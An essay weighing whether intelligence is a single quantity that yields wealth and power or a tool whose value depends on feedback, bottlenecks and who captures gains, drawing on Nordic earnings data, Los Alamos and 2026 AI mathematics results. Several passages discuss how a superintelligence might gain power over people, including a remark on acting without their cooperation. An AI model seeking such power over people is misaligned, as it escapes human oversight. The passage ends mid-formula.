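# Whether intelligence is a single quantity that brings economic success, or a tool whose value depends on the problems available

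## The two views and what separates them

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what intelligence is worth. Some take a scalar view, in which one number can express how intelligent a person or machine is, and a higher number brings more success in nearly every field. Others take a tool view, in which the value of intelligence in a given field depends on the problems it can solve there. The difference matters most for superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Such a system would bring great wealth and power to itself or whoever controls it if the scalar view is right, but would transform some fields and leave others much as they are if the tool view is right.

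In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The columnist Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, recounts that OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks this might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Much less happened outside mathematics. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, described people still commuting, sitting at screens and collecting their pay, while productivity grew at a decent but unremarkable rate. Long-distance trucking employed slightly more people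 than ten years before.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offered a different emphasis when he told economists at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok to expect significant and rapid change. Clark (2026) published the speech in *Import AI 477* with an introduction that placed the world in the early stages of the singularity, a period of runaway technological change.

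Several explanations fit these facts. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other frictions. Others suspect that intelligence has diminishing returns. The gains may also be late, as they were with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live. All three explanations could produce the same growth figures in a single year, so the quiet economy of 2026 is weak evidence for either view.

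### The scalar view

At full strength the argument runs like this:

1. Minds and machines differ in one general capacity, and whatever has more of it does better at nearly every task that needs thought.
2. Humans occupy a short stretch of the scale, with a great deal of room above them.
3. Machines can climb into that room, because more computing power makes them more capable and capable machines can help to build better ones.
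4. Wealth and power come largely from solving problems, so a gain in general capacity becomes a gain in both.

Therefore a superintelligence would outdo people in nearly every field, and wealth and power would follow in proportion, or faster.

The usual picture of how far intelligence could exceed the human level comes from Yudkowsky (2008). *My Childhood Role Model* argues that the village idiot and Einstein, whom people imagine at opposite ends of a line, are close neighbours in the space of possible brain designs. Their brains have the same parts, and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. This is a fair reason to doubt that Einstein marks the upper limit of intelligence. It is weaker evidence of how valuable intelligence beyond his would be, because it measures distance in brain design, and a tiny distance on that measure already separates Einstein's achievements from the village idiot's.

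In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bases his claim that machines can become more intelligent on measured trends. He writes that spending on computing and data has produced predictable gains over many orders of magnitude, and that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. Many people add recursive self-improvement to this argument, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco depends on this loop, and doubts that it should.

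The step from intelligence to power is the most important in the argument and the least supported. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has supported it with a comparison: intelligence accounts for human power over gorillas, so machines that exceed human intelligence could be very powerful relative to humans. The essayist Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, answers that the comparison depicts helplessness without explaining how it comes about. Anyone who makes the argument has to explain what the machine can accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. The comparison also faces a historical difficulty, because people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before they had rifles or logging roads.

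Altman puts the link to wealth in stronger terms. *Three Observations* states that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is "super-exponential in nature". The remark about logarithms can be written as I = log R, where I is intelligence and R is resources. If value grew exponentially with intelligence, as e^(kI), it would equal R^k, a fixed power of spending. Super-exponential value must eventually grow faster than every such power, so that each doubling of spending eventually multiplies value by more than the previous doubling did. The two statements together therefore predict increasing returns to money, which an economist could test in dollars without measuring intelligence.

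Altman is more guarded in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress. He says that with plenty of both, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else, so his claim depends on two things besides intelligence.

### The tool view

The rival argument starts from what thinking does:

1. Thinking draws conclusions from information, and it cannot draw out more than the information contains.
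2. A conclusion about the world remains a guess until something checks it, and a check may take a millisecond or ten years.
3. Most results that people pay for also need materials, machines, permission, trust or time.
4. Fields differ enormously in all of these respects.

The marginal return to intelligence is how much more people achieve when slightly more intelligence is applied to a task and everything else stays the same. This return differs from field to field, and in some fields it can fall almost to zero while important problems remain unsolved.

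AI could be powerful and keep improving even if the sceptics are right. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, breaks the case for superintelligence into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction includes a direction, a speed and a scale, and Williams concludes that the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and the scale. Doubters also have a poor record of predicting what AI will be able to do. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven skill gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

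### Problems that thinking can solve

If intelligence is a tool, its value depends on which problems thinking can solve. That depends mostly on whether the needed information exists, someone can check answers quickly, and the other inputs are available.

The investor Clifford Sosin is concerned mainly with information. "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That", an essay that Smith quotes at length (and that a footnote in Noahpinion suggests Sosin prompted an AI to write), describes people as knowing scattered facts about the world and using reasoning to fill the gaps. Better reasoning goes very far where the missing facts can be worked out from the known ones. A mathematician can prove a theorem from axioms that everyone already has, but whether a new compound will damage a human liver does not follow from anything yet written down, so someone has to find out. In *The limit of intelligence is contact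 with reality*, Sébastien summarises Sosin as placing law, coding and mathematics in the first group, and biology, materials, economies and ecosystems in the second, where reasoning cannot replace experiment. Sosin still expects effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, but not overnight.

The sorting works better on single problems than on whole fields, which are too coarse. Biology includes predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, on which AI has done extremely well, and law includes predicting what a particular judge will decide next spring.

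Mukunda judges how much intelligence can do in a field by how fast and clear the feedback is. Coding, mathematics and weather forecasting pass this test because they have large stores of data, quick results and definite right answers, and Mukunda says financial markets pass too. Writing fails, as does curing cancer, where living systems take years to respond to an experiment. A cleverer researcher might choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results. Mukunda illustrates the value of correction with the race to fly in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac because the small models it was based on did not scale up. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. This is one anecdote, and the Wrights were intelligent too, but it does distinguish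 brilliance in design from the chance to find out that a design is wrong.

Sosin and Mukunda disagree about some cases, such as the weather. It is a complex system of the kind that Sosin regards as resistant to reasoning, yet it passes Mukunda's test. Both can be right, because daily feedback lets a forecaster improve, but only up to the limit set by the available information. In a chaotic system, even the smallest error in today's measurements grows into a large error in the forecast for next month, so some error will remain however well anyone uses the measurements. Statisticians call this remainder irreducible error.

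The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists in more detail what makes an answer easy to check: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality with little noise, and solutions can be ranked from worse to better. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A sudoku grid meets the conditions, but a new diet does not, because it takes a moment to propose and years to find out whether it helps a population. The law predicts which tasks AI will become good at, but not which are economically valuable, since a task like sudoku can be easy to check and still earn little money.

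Mukunda uses the same material to give a general reason to expect falling returns to intelligence. People first apply intelligence where feedback is fastest, which leaves the problems where intelligence is worth less. Paul Dirac recalled in 1975 that second-rate physicists had been able to do first-rate work during the quantum revolution, but returns in physics fell afterwards. In semiconductors, Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

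The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the set of checkable problems is fixed. Wei observes that people can make a problem easier to check by preparing for it. For example, a programmer who writes a thorough set of tests can then judge any candidate program immediately. If intelligence can be used for that preparation, it adds to the problems on which it is useful. It is an open question how often this is possible outside software and mathematics.

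### Four claims that people run together

Sceptics of the single-quantity view often make four claims together: that intelligence is not one number, that its returns diminish, that other inputs limit what it can achieve, and that its value goes to someone other than the thinker. Each could be true while the other three are false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Is intelligence a quantity?

On his website, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a well-known case against treating intelligence as a single quantity. He complains that technical people picture it like loudness, on one scale from a small animal to a genius, which makes it easy for them to imagine intelligence rising forever. He also calls the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless, according to a list of his claims in The New Atlantis. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson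 and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, so that no linear scale fits it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether even human intelligence is general.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes a more exact objection, which comes from the psychologist Joel Michell. An attribute is a quantity only if its instances can be ordered and also add up, so that a larger amount consists of smaller amounts. Length meets both conditions, but nobody has shown that intelligence does. An IQ score measures how far a person is from the average of a reference group. Because the scale has no zero, a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. Brock compares it with the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks minerals by which one scratches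 which. Corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, though each pair is one step apart on the scale.

A ranking alone can't support claims about proportions, because squaring every score keeps the ranking but changes the shape of every curve drawn against the scores. "Linear" and "exponential" therefore have no meaning unless something fixes the units. Altman's logarithm fixes them by tying intelligence to spending. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft went further and reportedly treated general AI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Brock objects that profit is a fact about a firm. One could add that if intelligence means whatever earns money, "intelligence earns money" is true by definition.

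Kelly's conclusion is still too strong. The Mohs scale still predicts which minerals will scratch which others, and a system that beat every human at each of fifty separate abilities would be formidable even without an overall score. The scalar view does lose a narrower claim, that one ability can be inferred from another. Without a common factor behind both abilities, an investor could infer little about how well a system would run a factory from its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together is a statistical question.

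### Do its returns diminish?

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet criticised the idea of a machine with an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", he wrote, in posts that Noahpinion reproduces. The ratio describes how efficiently a learner turns experience into skill, so a more intelligent learner needs less experience to cope with new situations. No learner can extract more from its experience than the experience contains, so the ratio has a maximum. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. He grants that individual humans fall somewhat short of the bound and that machines will have greater speed and better memory, but argues that people can mostly get these from external tools.

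The obvious reply is that a limit on efficiency does not limit speed, memory or the number of copies. Suppose a person extracts 80 percent of what the data allow. A perfect learner would extract only 1.25 times as much from the same data. But a thousand copies of that learner, each running a hundred times as fast as the person, could get through 100,000 times as much data in a day. Smith makes the point about copies, arguing that the supply of human minds depends on birth rates, whereas anyone with the capital can build another data centre.

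In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the programmer Towell disputes the claim about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still relate only a handful at a time, and so can't see a pattern that involves all of them together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which handles interactions among far more parts than a person can keep in mind. Towell also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method is best on all possible problems, and infers that human thinking is near its optimum only for the kinds of problems human ancestors faced.

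The point about memory is better than the one about the theorem. The theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern, so it cannot show that people do badly at any particular problem they care about. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, so it shows what a larger working memory can do once the measurements exist.

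The replies therefore refute Chollet's bound as a limit on what machines can achieve, but not the tool view. A system that runs faster or in more copies can process more data only if more data are available.

Computer science offers another way to think about diminishing returns, which is to measure the problem instead of the mind. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, the engineer Adams (2026) argues that intelligence has no technical definition but the hardness of a computational problem does. Complexity theory classes problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. If each added item doubles the steps, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Faster hardware can't change that growth rate, but a better method sometimes can. Finding better methods is what intelligence is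 for, so hardness limits the gains from speed more firmly than the gains from ingenuity.

### Do other inputs limit it?

Chollet had made a different argument in 2017, and people still confuse the two. He argued then that software is one part of a larger process, which sets a hard limit on how useful it can be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, responded that December with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which examined whether his particular arguments were valid and did not try to make the whole case for an explosion. In *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?*, Oberbrunner (2026) objects that limited usefulness is no reason to think that machines will stop getting smarter. Oberbrunner is correct, but concedes the point at issue here, which is what the added intelligence would be worth.

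Economists call inputs complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other, and the scarce complement that limits output is the bottleneck. Mukunda's example is the Manhattan Project. By the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation, Los Alamos, with its famous physicists, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. A small share of the cost does not mean a small contribution. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. In programming, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster, and that people remain the bottleneck in the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

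One formula expresses all of this. Let X be the amount of thinking, Z the amount of everything else, and a the weight on thinking, between 0 and 1. Output Y is a weighted average of the two:

Y = (a·X^r + (1 − a)·Z^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

The number s is the elasticity of substitution. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other input, a producer who minimises costs will raise the ratio of thinking to the other input by s percent. A high s means that thinking can easily stand in for the rest. When s is infinite the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean, at s = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and at s = 0.5 it is the harmonic mean. Take two equally weighted inputs that both start at 1, and let only thinking grow:

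| Thinking | Harmonic mean (s = 0.5) | Geometric mean (s = 1) | Arithmetic mean (s infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 5,000.5 |
| Without limit | stops at 2 | no limit | no limit |

The harmonic column describes what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a job is half thinking and half waiting, infinitely fast thinking halves the time and so doubles the output. In the geometric column, each extra unit of thinking adds less than the one before, but output never stops growing, so diminishing returns are not the same as a limit on output.

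Any elasticity s below one implies a ceiling on output. With equal weights and s = 0.8, the ceiling is 16 times the starting output. With s = 0.5 and a weight on thinking of a = 0.9, it is 10 times. Even with a bottleneck, a sixteenfold rise in output would be a transformation, so judging how much the bottleneck matters requires estimates of s and a.

The formula also suggests that we can tell a bottleneck from a true limit of knowledge by checking whether more of the other input helps. In the harmonic case with thinking at 100, doubling the thinking raises output from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling the other input raises it to 3.92. If the obstacle is irreducible error, more laboratories or staff would not help either.

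Defenders of the scalar view can reasonably reply that Z need not stay fixed. A superintelligence could design cheaper laboratories, or find methods that need fewer experiments, and so enlarge the scarce input or raise s. The dispute is then about how quickly it could do this, which depends on what the scarce input is in each field.

### Who receives the value?

Capture is the share of an idea's value that goes to the person or firm that produced it. It can be small even when intelligence achieves a great deal. In Fortune (2025), Altman says that the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years, and he compares AI to the transistor, whose value spread throughout society. Such falling prices pass much of the gain to customers. Similarly, anyone can use a published theorem without paying the person who proved it.

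Conversely, a trader who reacts a moment before everyone else can earn a fortune while adding very little to what the economy produces. Earnings are therefore poor evidence of how much intelligence has created.

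## Human ability, earnings and power

Earnings can still test another claim of the scalar view, that more intelligent people get more for themselves. The best records for this come from the Nordic countries, whose armies tested the reasoning of most young men for decades. Researchers can match those scores to the men's earnings some twenty years later.

### Conscripts and their later wages

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) followed 59,387 Swedish men who took the army's compulsory test at 18 or 19, and tracked their wages from age 35 to 45. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used scores from the same army in *Are CEOs born leaders?* and describe a test with four parts: reasoning from instructions, synonyms, spatial puzzles about folded metal, and technical understanding. The army reports the combined result on a scale from 1 to 9,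 where each step is half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points.

Across most of the wage range, men with higher wages had clearly higher scores. Above €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. That corresponds to an IQ of 115, which about one person in six reaches. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than men who earned just less, even though they earned twice as much as the top 2 to 3 percent (Linköping University, 2023). Scores also levelled off, less sharply, among the most prestigious occupations.

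Additional IQ above 115 may still help people earn more. The plateau is in the average ability of people at each income, and the average income of people at each ability can look quite different. Suppose a country has 10,000 people of good ability, of whom 1 percent reach the top income bracket, and 100 people of extraordinary ability, of whom 10 percent do. The bracket then contains 100 people of good ability and ten of extraordinary ability, so its average ability is unremarkable even though the extraordinary people were ten times as likely to reach it.

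When ability and earnings are only loosely correlated, top earners' average ability is only modestly high. If both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, people whose earnings are z standard deviations above the mean have an average ability r × z standard deviations above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners average z = 2.67, so a correlation of 0.4 puts their average ability at 1.07, close to the Swedish figure. But in this model average ability keeps rising with income, so something else must cause the flat stretch and the dip. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes one possible cause. Denrell and Liu simulated people whose early successes made later successes more likely. Moderately skilled people with a lucky start caught up with the most skilled, and because there were far more of them, they took most of the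 top places.

The Swedish plateau has not appeared in data from Finland or Norway. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö ran the same analysis on more than 300,000 Finnish conscripts. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar below the top tenth of earners, but within the top tenth the Finnish curve gets steeper. Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average score around the 60th percentile, those at the 90th percentile of earnings around the 68th, and those in the top 1 percent around the 80th. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then found the same shape in Norway as in Finland, using over 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 percent of earners score one standard deviation above the median earner. Hardly any top earners have the lowest scores,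 though some high-scoring men earn very little.

Nobody has explained the difference. Terviö suggests that rich Swedes may take more of their income as capital gains, or that Sweden's future top earners took the test less seriously, but has no economic mechanism to explain why two such similar countries would differ. Sample size may also matter, since Wash Park Prophet (2023), a lawyer's blog, notes that the Swedish top 1 percent comes to only about 590 men. The other two countries, with several times as many men, are better evidence than Sweden alone, so the plateau is a weak basis for a general claim that ability stops raising earnings. In all three countries, top earners are on average clever but not exceptional.

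These studies can't show how earnings vary with test scores within the top 4 percent of the population, because everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean receives the same grade, the highest of nine. This ceiling probably did not cause the Swedish plateau, which begins well below it, and Terviö found that much finer scores barely changed the Finnish curve.

Wages are also only part of income. In *The Capital Advantage*, Bastani, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) found that cognitive ability is more strongly associated with income from capital than with income from work, even after controlling for inheritance and parental background. In an earlier version, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) estimated that the association with capital income was almost three times as strong. Swedes with higher cognitive ability save more, hold more risky assets and choose shares with higher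 returns. Studies of wages therefore understate the financial benefits of ability, probably most among the rich.

### The best-paid jobs and the ablest people

Evidence on chief executives, whom large firms choose carefully and pay very highly, is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence is a single quantity that brings economic success. Adams and colleagues studied the military records of 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 0.1 percent for income but only the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. A psychologist's interview at age 18, which rated qualities such as emotional stability and initiative, predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive test did.

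The median large-company chief executive ranks in the top 5 percent when the cognitive score, the interview and height are combined. But male managers who had a better combination than that and did not get such a job in those seven years outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. The three traits account for only about a tenth of the extra pay that comes with the position.

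Some of the cleverest people may not want to be chief executives. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest in Science Norway that many would find the pressure and uncertainty not worth the money, and the columnist Simon Kuper argues in the NZ Herald that brilliant people often care more about learning than about getting rich. If so, human earnings understate what intelligence could earn. This matters for AI because an owner can direct a machine at whatever pays best. But preferences can't fully explain the weak link between ability and pay. Among men who did become chief executives, and presumably wanted to, pay rises with the three traits in nearly a straight line, but the traits explain little of the difference in pay between them.

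American researchers gave 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for 17- and 18-year-olds, to measure ability above the ceiling of ordinary tests. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews what became of them. One analysis divided more than 2,300 children in the top 1 percent of ability into quarters by score and compared their lives more than 25 years later. The top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent, or an income in the top 5 percent. These differences within the top 1 percent are good evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold.

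The effects are also large at the very top of the ability range. In two groups who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning, 37 percent of one group and 44 percent of the other earned doctorates, compared with under 2 percent of the general population, and 9 and 15 percent held patents, compared with about 1 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of ability, because the children were found through talent searches and may have had unusual encouragement.

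Psychologists find a general factor in human test scores, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many different tests. Lubinski and Benbow accept this factor but find that a person's pattern of abilities also matters. Of 563 gifted children, 160 had a publication or patent by age 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5 percent of the variation in the kind of work they produced, and adding spatial ability scores raised this to 18 percent. People's overall level of ability therefore helps to predict how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities helps to predict in which field.

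### Value that goes to other people

Patents and publications may measure what intelligence achieves better than wages do, because inventors keep little of what their inventions are worth. Dwarkesh Patel notes in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that Richard Trevithick, who built high-pressure steam engines, died in poverty.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators across the American economy outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. In his estimate, innovators capture around 7 percent of the value at first, and competition then erodes their profits by about 20 percent a year. If an invention yields the same benefit every year forever, and future benefits are discounted at 9 percent a year, the innovator's share of the total is 7 percent × 0.09 / (0.09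 + 0.20), or about 2.2 percent.

If this is roughly right, innovators create about $45 of value in total for each dollar they earn. Among the most able people, earnings could then barely rise with ability while contributions rose steeply. The most extreme cases are in medicine. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites an argument that about 100 scientists have saved over 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin and the chlorination of water. The figure includes every life saved by these discoveries, though someone else would surely have made some of them a few years later.

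People can also earn far more than their ability explains. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) finds that wages in finance rose steeply over several decades, but finance workers' measured talent did not improve, either on average or at the top. The economists infer that these workers were earning growing rents, meaning pay above what was needed to keep them in the job.

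People often predict both that a superintelligent AI would make the world much richer and that its owner would capture much of the gain. The first could happen without the second, since the owner of an AI that invented a great deal might receive only a few percent of the gain. A few percent of an enormous gain is still a fortune, and an owner who kept the inventions secret might keep more, but Nordhaus's estimate gives no reason to expect an inventor's wealth to grow as fast as the value of the inventions.

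### Intelligence and power

Patel's essay is mainly about power. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the objection because his definition in effect equated intelligence with power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. He attributes power to having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He adds that AI is getting smarter through training on tasks such as coding, which is not strongly connected to power.

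Some evidence supports the other side. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* reports that about half of the American leaders in its sample attended a university whose average test scores put its students in the top 1 percent of ability. That is about fifty times that group's share of the population. The proportion was lowest, at 20.6 percent, among members of the House of Representatives, who must win elections.

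But attending such a university is a poor substitute for a test score, because family money can help a student get in and the degree itself helps a graduate's career. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate, made by the same method, that 38.6 percent of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies were in the top 1 percent. Using test scores from Sweden, they found that only 17 percent of large-company chief executives were in the top 4 percent. Swedish companies are smaller, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

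A reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably couldn't, and the near absence of low scores among Nordic top earners suggests that other kinds of success also nearly require some ability. Patel grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But a mind can't give itself an office that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. A superintelligence would have to persuade people to give it authority, or find a way to act without their cooperation. Patel expects automated firms that outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, not a lone schemer or a coup.

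### Individuals and nations

Intelligence seems to matter more for whole countries than for the people in them. The economist Garett Jones, whose work Patel draws on, argues this in *Hive Mind* (2015). An extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages for an individual, but an extra point in a country's average goes with roughly 6 percent higher income per person. Jones attributes the gap to spillovers. People with higher scores tend to save and cooperate more, and they can run production processes in which one person's mistake ruins everyone's work. Patel uses the same idea to explain how Britain could prosper from having many people like Trevithick while Trevithick himself died poor.

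The national figures are much less reliable than the Nordic ones. Many of them come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who published average IQs for 185 countries in 2002. They had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest from the scores of neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish institution for people with developmental disabilities. Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the African studies and found that Lynn had left out many samples with higher scores without following a consistent rule. In 2020 the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use the data.

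Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann avoid the worst of these problems by using international school tests in mathematics and science, and they also find that countries with higher scores grew faster. But better data do not settle whether higher scores make countries richer or wealth raises scores, because rich countries have better schools, food and health care. Test scores can also change quickly. Terviö reports that the average Finnish conscript's grade rose from 5.05 to 5.87 over about thirteen birth years, before the army reset the scale. This gain of roughly six IQ points was far too fast to come from a change in the population's genes. Wealth's effect on scores therefore probably explains some of Jones's sixfold difference, though nobody knows how much.

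Spillovers still matter for AI, because a company can run millions of copies of one system. But minds do not always combine well. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky describes how Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes their loss to the slowness of human speech, which copies of an AI could avoid. The kind of work also matters, because a chess move is a single decision, while an economy can divide its work among millions of workers.

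### Los Alamos

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Mukunda replies that the United States already tried this when it gathered Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and other physicists at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb, and that the laboratory received only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's money.

The order of events, unlike that share, shows what more thinking would have achieved. By early May 1945, Los Alamos had the uranium bomb ready except for the uranium, but the plants in Tennessee did not produce enough of it until July. During those months the marginal return to intelligence on that bomb's design was close to zero, because a cleverer laboratory would still have had to wait for the uranium.

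In 1944 physicists found from reactor samples that plutonium would start its chain reaction too early for the simple gun design that worked with uranium. They had to invent another method, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. The plant that made the plutonium cost about a fifth of the project's budget, and without the new method its output would have been useless for a bomb. A small amount of thinking saved a very large investment, as one would expect when the two are complements.

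The 4 percent also understates how much thought the project needed, since scientists and engineers elsewhere had to work out how to separate uranium. They made most progress with methods that used huge amounts of electricity, and in November 1942 the project gave up on the gas centrifuge as a production method. Later engineers made centrifuges work with about a fiftieth of the energy of gaseous diffusion, one of the wartime methods. A mind well beyond the human range might have designed such a centrifuge sooner and needed a much smaller plant. Los Alamos is therefore weak evidence of how much industry a greater genius would need. It is still good evidence that genius needs industry, since even the better design would have required strong materials, precise bearings and time to test them.

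### Einstein and the chimpanzee

In 2017 Chollet used the cleverest humans as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argued that if the brain mainly determined what people can do, those with IQs far above the normal range would live extraordinary lives, solve problems thought impossible, and take over the world, but in practice they don't. He concluded that circumstances limit people more than their brains do, and that a superhuman mind in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person today.

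Yudkowsky replies on MIRI's website that people differ too little to support this. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. Nor could he have had complex mental machinery that others lack. If an ability needs ten genetic parts and half the population has each one, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and even Einstein's brain was only a slightly better version of the same design.

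Yudkowsky then asks why Chollet's argument would not also apply to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, yet humans have walked on the Moon. His other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned about it over centuries. He uses both examples to argue that minds can exceed the range of ability found among humans.

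This defeats Chollet's inference, but it also weakens some arguments for the scalar view. Differences among humans are too small to show whether a superintelligence would be weak or powerful, and nobody can extend the Nordic earnings curve to an IQ of 1,000. The chimpanzee comparison covers a much wider gap, but it doesn't isolate intelligence, because humans also have complex language, skilled hands and a culture that accumulates knowledge. Chollet answers that a gifted person 10,000 years ago had much the same brain but could achieve little with it, having no books and few hard problems to work on. Yudkowsky asks why a greater intelligence could not create its own opportunities, and do so much faster.

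AlphaGo Zero is the cleanest of these cases because only the player changed, but it is also the narrowest. The program was given the complete rules, could play millions of games against itself, and received the result as soon as each game ended. It is strong evidence that machines can far surpass people where practice is fast and results are clear, but much weaker evidence about fields where each trial takes years.

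Yudkowsky allows that progress depends on more than thinking. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology, and supposes that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. By Amdahl's law, this would mean about 2 percent of the original time went to things other than thinking. If that share were 20 percent, the same researchers would make progress only about five times as fast.

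## Mathematics

Pure mathematics comes closer than any other field to depending on thought alone, because it needs no experiments and a computer can check a finished proof. If anything limits the return to intelligence here, it must be the problems themselves or what people can do with the answers.

### What AI proved in 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry, according to Fortune (2026). A more famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture, followed in July. It goes back to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939 and is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

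Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, raised the question with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable worked on it during the World Cup final. It led to a map in three variables, which Alpöge posted on July 20 and which appears in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. With u = 1 + xy, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to

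(u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

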